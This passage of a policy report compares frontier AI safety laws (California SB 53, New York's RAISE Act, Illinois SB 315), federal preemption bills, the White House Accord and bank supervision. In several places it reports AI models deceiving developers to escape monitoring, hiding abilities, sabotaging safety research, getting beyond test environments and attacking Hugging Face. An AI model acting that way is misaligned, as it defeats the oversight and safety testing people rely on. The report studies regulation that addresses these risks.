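California relies even more than the EU on companies' own declarations. SB 53 lets developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks, but it directly penalises them for departing from those frameworks.

The central duty, as worded in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The document must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

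1. following national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the test results
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering
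8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry out these procedures
10. managing the risks of models that the company uses internally, including models that get around its oversight

The word "approaches" leaves the company much freedom. A developer could probably satisfy the fifth topic by writing that it decides case by case whether to use outside evaluators. The full Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), still sets some lower limit by defining a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and penalising a developer that fails to publish a compliant one. This probably rules out a framework with no safeguards but allows one with weak safeguards.

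The tenth topic makes California's law clearer than the EU's about models that only the company's staff use.

A company that trains a model above the Act's compute threshold needs a framework only if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. If a company with $400 million in revenue trained such a model and failed to report a critical safety incident, it would violate the Act, but the attorney general could not seek a penalty under it.

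### Enforced self-regulation without the approval

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a similar method in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). He thought government rules were often too general to fit any particular company and too slow to change, while voluntary self-regulation depended on goodwill. Under his scheme, the government would make each company write rules for its own circumstances, and a regulator would approve them or send them back if they were too weak. The company's compliance staff would do most of the inspecting, government inspectors would check that those staff were doing their job, and the law would punish violations of the approved rules.

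Under California's SB 53, the company writes the rules and the state can punish it for breaking them, as in Braithwaite's scheme, but no official has to approve the framework or even read it. Braithwaite foresaw that companies might write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and approval was his main protection against this.

The omission fits the aims of the legislators, who had already seen Governor Newsom veto a stronger bill. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and said that it relied on transparency. An earlier version would have come closer to Braithwaite's inspections. According to the committee, it required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final Act has no such requirement.

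### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois copied most of California's method, including the ten topics and the compute and revenue thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments to New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on July 6 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

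| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the costs | Every year, with a fee |
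| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the supervising office's costs. This registration is a little like licensing, but the office does not judge whether any model is safe. It learns whom it has to supervise from the statement, which lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts.

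New York also gives its officials slightly more control over the company's choices. Both states ask large developers for a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to the new schedule.

The office could also take on some of the reviewing that Braithwaite wanted. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review the companies' frameworks. The Act does not expressly let the office reject a framework for weak safeguards. The state announced the office's first full-time employee only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

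Illinois's annual audit requirement is the larger change. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar except for the audit, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The registration duty starts in January 2027. The duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

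Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

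In an audit of this kind, the auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act, which includes following its own framework. The Act does not require an opinion on whether the framework is strict enough. The audit would therefore catch a company that promised monthly tests and ran them twice a year, but not one that promised only two tests a year when its models needed twelve.

California has since passed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*), and became law on September 9 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards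 for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analysed an early version of that bill, whose minimum standards applied to audits required by other state laws. SB 53 requires no audits. The two laws still weaken the old reason for waiting until 2030, because if California now added an audit duty like Illinois's, it would already have a system for registering the auditors.

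### Why a company might promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason not to make it. How strong that reason is depends on the expected fine. Suppose a developer sees a 1 in 5 chance that it will have to break a strict promise, and a 1 in 4 chance that the state would then find out and win in court. At California's maximum for one violation, putting the promise in the framework costs on average

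0.2 × 0.25 × $1 million = $50,000

Even with legal fees and bad publicity added, the expected cost of a small fine would hardly lead a large developer to rewrite its safety policy. But a 5% chance of a $1 billion fine has an expected cost of $50 million, which would give the company's lawyers a good reason to remove the promise it might break. Higher fines can therefore make companies keep more of their promises but also promise less, unless the law says what a framework has to promise. An analysis by the California Legislature lists a late cut in the state's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which weakened both effects.

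A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The compliance framework was the more developed of the two on cyberattacks, sorting models into tiers by how much they could help an attacker. The voluntary policy then in force had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but treated cyberattacks as a subject for further study. SB 53 names cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could hardly have left them out of its compliance framework.

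SB 53 had less influence on promises to delay a model. It requires a company to describe how it reviews safeguards before release, but not when it would hold a model back. Anthropic could therefore put its promises about delay only in its voluntary policy. The pause commitment that it dropped in February 2026 would not have been much better protected in the framework that SB 53 requires, because the company could have removed it there too.

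The Act can still apply to some promises a company makes outside the framework the Act requires. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general could also argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is a "frontier AI framework", since the definition covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls them. Anthropic could answer that the Act requires "a" framework and that it has published one. A court might accept either reading. If the attorney general won, companies would have less to gain from keeping two documents, but they might also stop publishing voluntary promises.

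### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

A company may also write an ambitious promise and later read it narrowly. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of doing this with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the accusation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this level required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them, and so broken a framework that SB 53 required it to follow.

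OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

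Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It said OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and does not appear to have announced a finding since. The state's November suit against OpenAI arose from the later attack on Hugging Face. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not ask a court to decide which reading was right.

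It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI broke the law, but the episode shows how the method can fail. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met the condition. If courts accepted the company's reading whenever the text was unclear, developers could reduce their legal risk by writing vague frameworks. Under Braithwaite's scheme, a regulator could have asked what the sentence meant before anyone relied on it.

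Because OpenAI had published its framework and its safety report, outsiders such as the Midas Project could compare the two sentence by sentence and challenge the company. SB 53 requires large developers to keep publishing both kinds of document, including a summary of the steps they took to follow the framework for each new model. OpenAI published such material before the law existed, when it could still have chosen to stop.

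### Comparing and raising the minimum

Defenders of the method can accept that SB 53 requires little and reply that legislators can require more later. Once every large developer has to publish a framework on the same ten topics, outsiders can compare the frameworks, and legislators can more easily require a safeguard that most companies already use. The legislature made part of this argument when it found that major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily but not all reported consistently enough to protect the public.

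Illinois strengthened this approach by adding audits a little over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but a year later, in August 2026, it asked California to expand the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

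OpenAI made its request a month after its own models attacked Hugging Face. It was already paying for such measures, and it complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. The $500 million revenue test would limit this protection if California applied the new duties only to large developers.

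The states have been much slower to raise the minimum content. All three laws list the same ten topics, and the additions so far concern registration, speed and verification. New York's wording is somewhat more demanding, but it replaced a stronger rule. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the earlier text required a safety protocol specific enough for a reader to readily determine whether the company had followed it, and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments contain neither provision.

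Restoring the first of these would be a good start. Consider two sentences that a company might write about cyberattacks:

- "We evaluate our models for cyber capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards."
- "If a model completes the 32-step network break-in even once in ten attempts, we will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards."

Both sentences address the second and third topics in SB 53. The first sentence would allow almost any conduct, but an auditor could check whether a company had complied with the second.

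A law could require the second kind of sentence without choosing the test or the number. For each catastrophic risk that the statute names, a framework would have to state:

1. a measurable threshold, and the test that shows whether a model has reached it
2. what the company will not do with the model until specified safeguards are in place
3. who, outside the team that built the model, decides whether the threshold has been reached
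4. what happens if the test is inconclusive

The EU's code already requires measurable limits. The fourth item would have mattered most in the OpenAI dispute, because the company could not measure long-range autonomy directly. If its framework had promised to apply the safeguards whenever the tests left doubt, the dispute would have been about how strong the evidence was rather than what a sentence meant.

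To stop companies from avoiding these requirements, legislators could require courts to interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. Legislators could also treat every public document in which a developer sets out its safety rules as part of its framework, though companies might respond by publishing less.

These requirements would not stop a company from choosing a lenient threshold, such as nine successful break-ins out of ten. Someone would need the power to reject such a number, either by approving each framework, as Braithwaite proposed, or by setting a common threshold. Schuett and colleagues doubted in 2024 that governments had the expertise to set the numbers. But rejecting an obviously weak framework takes less expertise than writing a good one, especially when an official can compare it with several competitors' frameworks.

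New York could do part of this without new legislation. Its office can adopt rules to carry out the Act, and could use them to define what it means to describe a safeguard "in detail". It can also consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. A rule that set the thresholds would be easier to challenge in court, because the Act's explicit powers cover reporting and publication, not the choice of safeguards.

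## National floors, state laws and the United States dispute over preemption

Congress could override whatever New York decides. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law displaces any conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. No federal statute yet sets safety duties for frontier developers, so the state laws stand.

### Floor, ceiling and recognition

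A federal rule can set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or a limit that they may not exceed (a ceiling). A state can also accept compliance with a federal rule instead of compliance with its own. Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within seven days. A state could set a shorter deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

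| Federal rule | California (15 days) | New York (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Developers report within seven days | The 72-hour deadline still applies |
| Ceiling | Developers report within seven days | The 72-hour deadline is void |
| Recognised as equivalent | A federal report satisfies state law | The state could refuse, because the federal rule is slower |

SB 53 already lets California recognize federal rules on incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule then counts as complying with California's, even if California never receives the report. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53. This clause does not cover safety frameworks.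 SB 53 also sets a ceiling on local regulation by barring cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Floors can be hard to apply because it isn't always clear which of two laws is stricter. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026. Parts of the state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, which the draft's definition did not. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the state laws include. It would not be obvious to a court which definition protected the public better, so a floor works best if Congress applies it to each duty separately.

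### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred pledges to either a floor or a ceiling. The main one is the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, which states that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking
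2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them

The National Law Review points out that the Accord does not define independence, specify what auditors should test or require companies to publish the results. The Accord also names no supervising agency and does not state what a board must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. It does raise the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

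The dates the White House announced on December 3 cover all four layers. According to Reuters, each company is to hire an auditor by December 31, form its internal team and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, the same date as the board committee's review.

A president cannot create a legal duty by signing a joint statement, so Trump's signature gives no one new power to punish a breach, and neither do the dates.

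The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the FTC could treat the Accord like other public promises. But the Accord is worded as what companies "should" do, so signing it is not a claim about what the signatory does. The FTC would have a strong case against a company that announced in January that an independent auditor was checking its controls when it had hired nobody. The case would be much weaker if the company had hired an auditor who spent two days on the job, because the Accord sets no minimum for an audit.

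The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, and the company risks penalties only if it then violates that order. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic members in 2025, so the commission seems unlikely to pursue signatories to his Accord against his wishes. The Accord therefore binds companies only slightly, through the specific factual claims they make about their compliance.

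The government has stronger tools outside the Accord. Cato describes export controls as a de facto market ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and asks whether officials might punish a broken promise in the same way. Nothing in the Accord authorises or limits this. Cato fears that the executive could impose sanctions with little justification. With that much discretion, it could also punish a company that had kept every promise, which would give the company less reason to keep them.

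### The case for self-policing

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI called for slower development. Two weeks later, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He replied that strong regulation would drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", as reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

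Cato argues more carefully that internal controls and outside audits can reveal a flaw before it hurts anyone, and that companies can adjust both as their models change. It adds that companies can choose a technically capable auditor without waiting for the government to license one. The National Law Review adds that detailed technical rules could quickly become outdated. But a statute could set general requirements instead and still carry penalties. Cato concedes that a new developer that never signed the Accord would have no duty under it unless courts came to treat the Accord as the industry's standard of care.

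Critics object to letting the companies decide what counts as safe. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor.

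The critics' best evidence is that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which the companies' own controls failed and models got beyond their test environments. But the incidents don't show that a government inspector would have done better, and the administration can fairly question whether anyone in government has the skills to do such inspections.

### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

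Opponents of state AI laws first tried to stop them without putting federal rules in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass by a simple majority but exclude provisions with little effect on the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that, to avoid this exclusion, the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to broadband grants, so that states would have to comply to receive the money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

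The states continued to pursue their own legislation. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described bills in California, New York and Michigan that would all require major developers to publish their safety protocols.

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and called for a federal law to preempt them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect in January as planned.

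The administration also pressured state legislators, including Republicans. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote.

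On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that combined preemption with federal safety rules. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have barred states for three years, with a possible renewal, from regulating how companies build models, while letting them regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

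In a joint letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the provision to challenge other state laws in court. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

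Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the ceiling on state law in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July with two more members from each party. Under the bill, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill, noted that it generally preserved state authority over how AI is used. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the ceiling would apply immediately and never expire, while the private auditing market that the bill relied on would take years to build. On that timeline, Illinois could have lost its audit requirement before the federal replacement was working.

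In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would have displaced state frontier laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking the model but, as Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out, not the harm of releasing it.

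Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concludes that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, since it had already been the target of what it regarded as arbitrary government action, but this does not explain the ban on stronger state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

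Trahan changed her position after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On November 19 her office published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would displace only less protective state laws, "to create a federal floor" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

### Three bills in December 2026

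Two more proposals followed. On December 2, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (Targeted News Service carried the announcement). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Both proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and would leave stronger state laws in force. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

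| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who sets safety standards | No binding federal standards | The regulator, through its approvals | The government |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
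| Who may block a model | The government | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| State law | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |

The most important difference between the bills is how they treat a model when nobody is sure it is safe, as with Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before release, so the regulator could hold the model back until the evidence improved. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and inconclusive tests would rarely support that finding. The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which should require less proof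 than a finding of imminent catastrophic risk but more than doubt.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows in detail how Trahan's approach could work. The regulator would write minimum requirements for company frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to follow a framework and hire an auditor each year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

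The text defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could be very lenient. Suppose a model is expected to produce $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass easily, even though its chance of causing a catastrophe is 100 times the 1 in 10,000 limit in the earlier national example. The people who benefit from the model might also not be the people it harms.

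Verification organisations would at least have a reason to be strict. The regulator would have to revoke an organisation's licence if the models it had verified did not meet the standard, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic's October draft had no such licence, and evaluators could have certified themselves. Bullock warned that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

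The SAFE AI Act would avoid that competition by using government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) partly supports this choice, arguing that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private market for assessors. But the institute also warns that a mandatory check before release is only as effective as the agency that runs it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

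The draft is also the most ambitious in other respects, as it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", with civil penalties for violations.

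A narrower bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would give shutdown powers to a different department, Homeland Security, which could order a company to slow or stop a system after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, so it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

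### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of a federal ceiling usually warn of a patchwork of state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, said fifty different state laws would leave America "falling behind China". So far only three states have frontier safety laws, and these are very similar. Where they differ, such as on reporting deadlines, a developer can usually comply with all three by following the strictest.

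The argument for preemption is stronger when states regulate the model itself. In November, Governor Newsom released expert recommendations that would let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Because a developer trains one model for the whole country, a California cap on its research would in practice apply nationwide, though voters in other states had no say. States could also give conflicting orders that a developer could not satisfy by following the stricter one. For example, one state might require it to give outside researchers access to a model's weights, while another prohibited this to prevent theft.

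Compliance also takes a larger share of revenue from small companies. Suppose each state's law costs a developer $500,000 a year in legal work and reporting. Twenty such laws would cost $10 million a year, which is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million but only 0.05% for one that takes in $20 billion. The present laws mostly avoid this problem because their heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, where $10 million would be 2%. The problem would become serious if states lowered that threshold or if many more states passed laws.

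Supporters of a floor want states to be able to experiment. Illinois, for example, can find out whether yearly audits reveal anything useful before Congress requires them everywhere. States can also act when Congress does not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, said state legislators had been a "backstop for tech accountability" over the past two decades.

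A floor also insures the public against a weak federal rule. Let F be the strictness of the federal rule and S that of a state's. Then

protection under a floor = the higher of F and S

protection under a ceiling = F

If stricter rules are safer, a federal floor protects a state's residents at least as well as a ceiling set at the same level. But the choice between them may affect which federal rule Congress can pass. Suppose California's law has a strictness of 4 on a scale of 10. Companies might accept a federal law of strictness 6 if it were a ceiling, but successfully lobby Congress to lower it to 2 if it were a floor. The ceiling would then give every state a strictness of 6, while the floor would leave California at 4 and states without their own laws at 2.

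A ceiling can therefore be worth accepting, but only if the federal rule is strong and stays strong. If a later administration stopped enforcing it, or advances in models made it inadequate, the states could not respond. The July FRONTIER Act risked this because it let the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous and the ceiling covered those models too, neither the regulator nor the states could require their developers to do more.

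Congress could reduce the risk by displacing each state duty only once its federal replacement is working. It could also restore the state duty if the regulator misses its deadlines or stops enforcing the replacement. This would answer the objection that preemption would begin years before the new audits. California's recognition clause already works somewhat like this for incident reports, except that California decides whether the federal rule is good enough. Companies would get less certainty than they want, since an old state duty could return.

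The December bills offer companies no ceiling on state rules in exchange for stricter federal ones, and they would probably still need the signature of a president whose staff opposed even Utah's bill. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. The sponsors may have to offer some preemption to win Republican votes. If so, they would gain most by insisting on binding federal standards first, because adding a ceiling to the revised FRONTIER Act would prevent states from setting the standards it lacks.

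## Rules for banks, medicine and other industries that use frontier models

Banks and hospitals that use frontier models already have regulators, whatever Congress decides about developers. These regulators can reach a developer in three ways. They can put duties on a bank or hospital, which then passes them on to its suppliers by contract. If a whole industry depends on one supplier, they can supervise that supplier directly. They can also apply product-safety law to a system built on the model, such as a program that reads X-rays.

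| Route | Whom the law binds | What the developer faces | Where the route stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The bank or other user | Terms that its customers negotiate | Developers that refuse the terms or have no contract |
| Direct supervision | A supplier that officials designate as critical | Inspections and recommendations | Developers that nobody has designated |
| Product safety | The company that sells the finished system | Requests for information about the model | All other uses of the model |

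### The European Central Bank's letter

Financial supervisors began to worry about frontier models when the models became good at breaking into computer systems. In its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board estimates that models can turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, a task that used to take experts days or weeks.

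On July 7, 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) told the large banks it supervises to show how they would defend themselves against AI-enabled cyberattacks. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), it gave their chief executives until October 31 to submit a plan with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wanted the banks to start by fixing software flaws faster, monitoring their networks more closely and checking their technology suppliers. ECB staff would then discuss each plan with the bank and compare the plans to find common weaknesses. To free up the banks' staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk by five months.

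The demand covered 110 banks, and the ECB planned no penalties for ignoring it, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called the European warning reasonable but preferred a less prescriptive approach. But the letter applies duties that banks already have under EU law, so a bank without a credible plan might be breaking that law, and the ECB could then act against it.

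The ECB can require banks to defend themselves, but it has no authority over the developer whose model an attacker uses. The banks have no contract with that developer covering the attacker's use, so they cannot demand stronger safeguards either. Only a rule on developers, such as the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, can require those safeguards.

A financial supervisor also cannot make a developer share its best model with the banks that have to defend against it. CNA's *ECB tells banks to draw up plans against AI attacks* reported that euro zone banks had no access to restricted models such as Mythos when the ECB sent its letter. In November the ECB still listed unequal access as a reason attackers might gain an advantage (EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026)). The developer may not be free to share its model either. Chi Onwurah, who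 chairs the British parliament's technology committee, said the White House had blocked Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026).

### From supervisor to bank to model supplier

The law behind the ECB's letter is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and control their suppliers. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about 29% of which began with a supplier's failure, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*.

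DORA specifies much of what a bank must put in its technology contracts. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists clauses on incident reports, disaster recovery, the return of data, audits and inspections, cooperation with regulators, subcontractors and the right to end the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also take part in tests that simulate realistic attacks.

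Suppose a bank uses a customer-service assistant that it bought from a software company, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The duty to fix flaws quickly would travel as follows:

1. DORA requires the bank to manage its technology risks, including those in services it buys.
2. The ECB's letter tells the bank to prepare for faster and more frequent fixes, and to reflect this in its suppliers' contracts.
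3. The bank asks the software company to fix critical flaws within 48 hours.
4. The software company cannot repair the model itself, so it asks the developer for the same promise.
5. If the developer refuses, the software company cannot safely make its own promise. The bank has to accept the risk, find another supplier or stop using the assistant.

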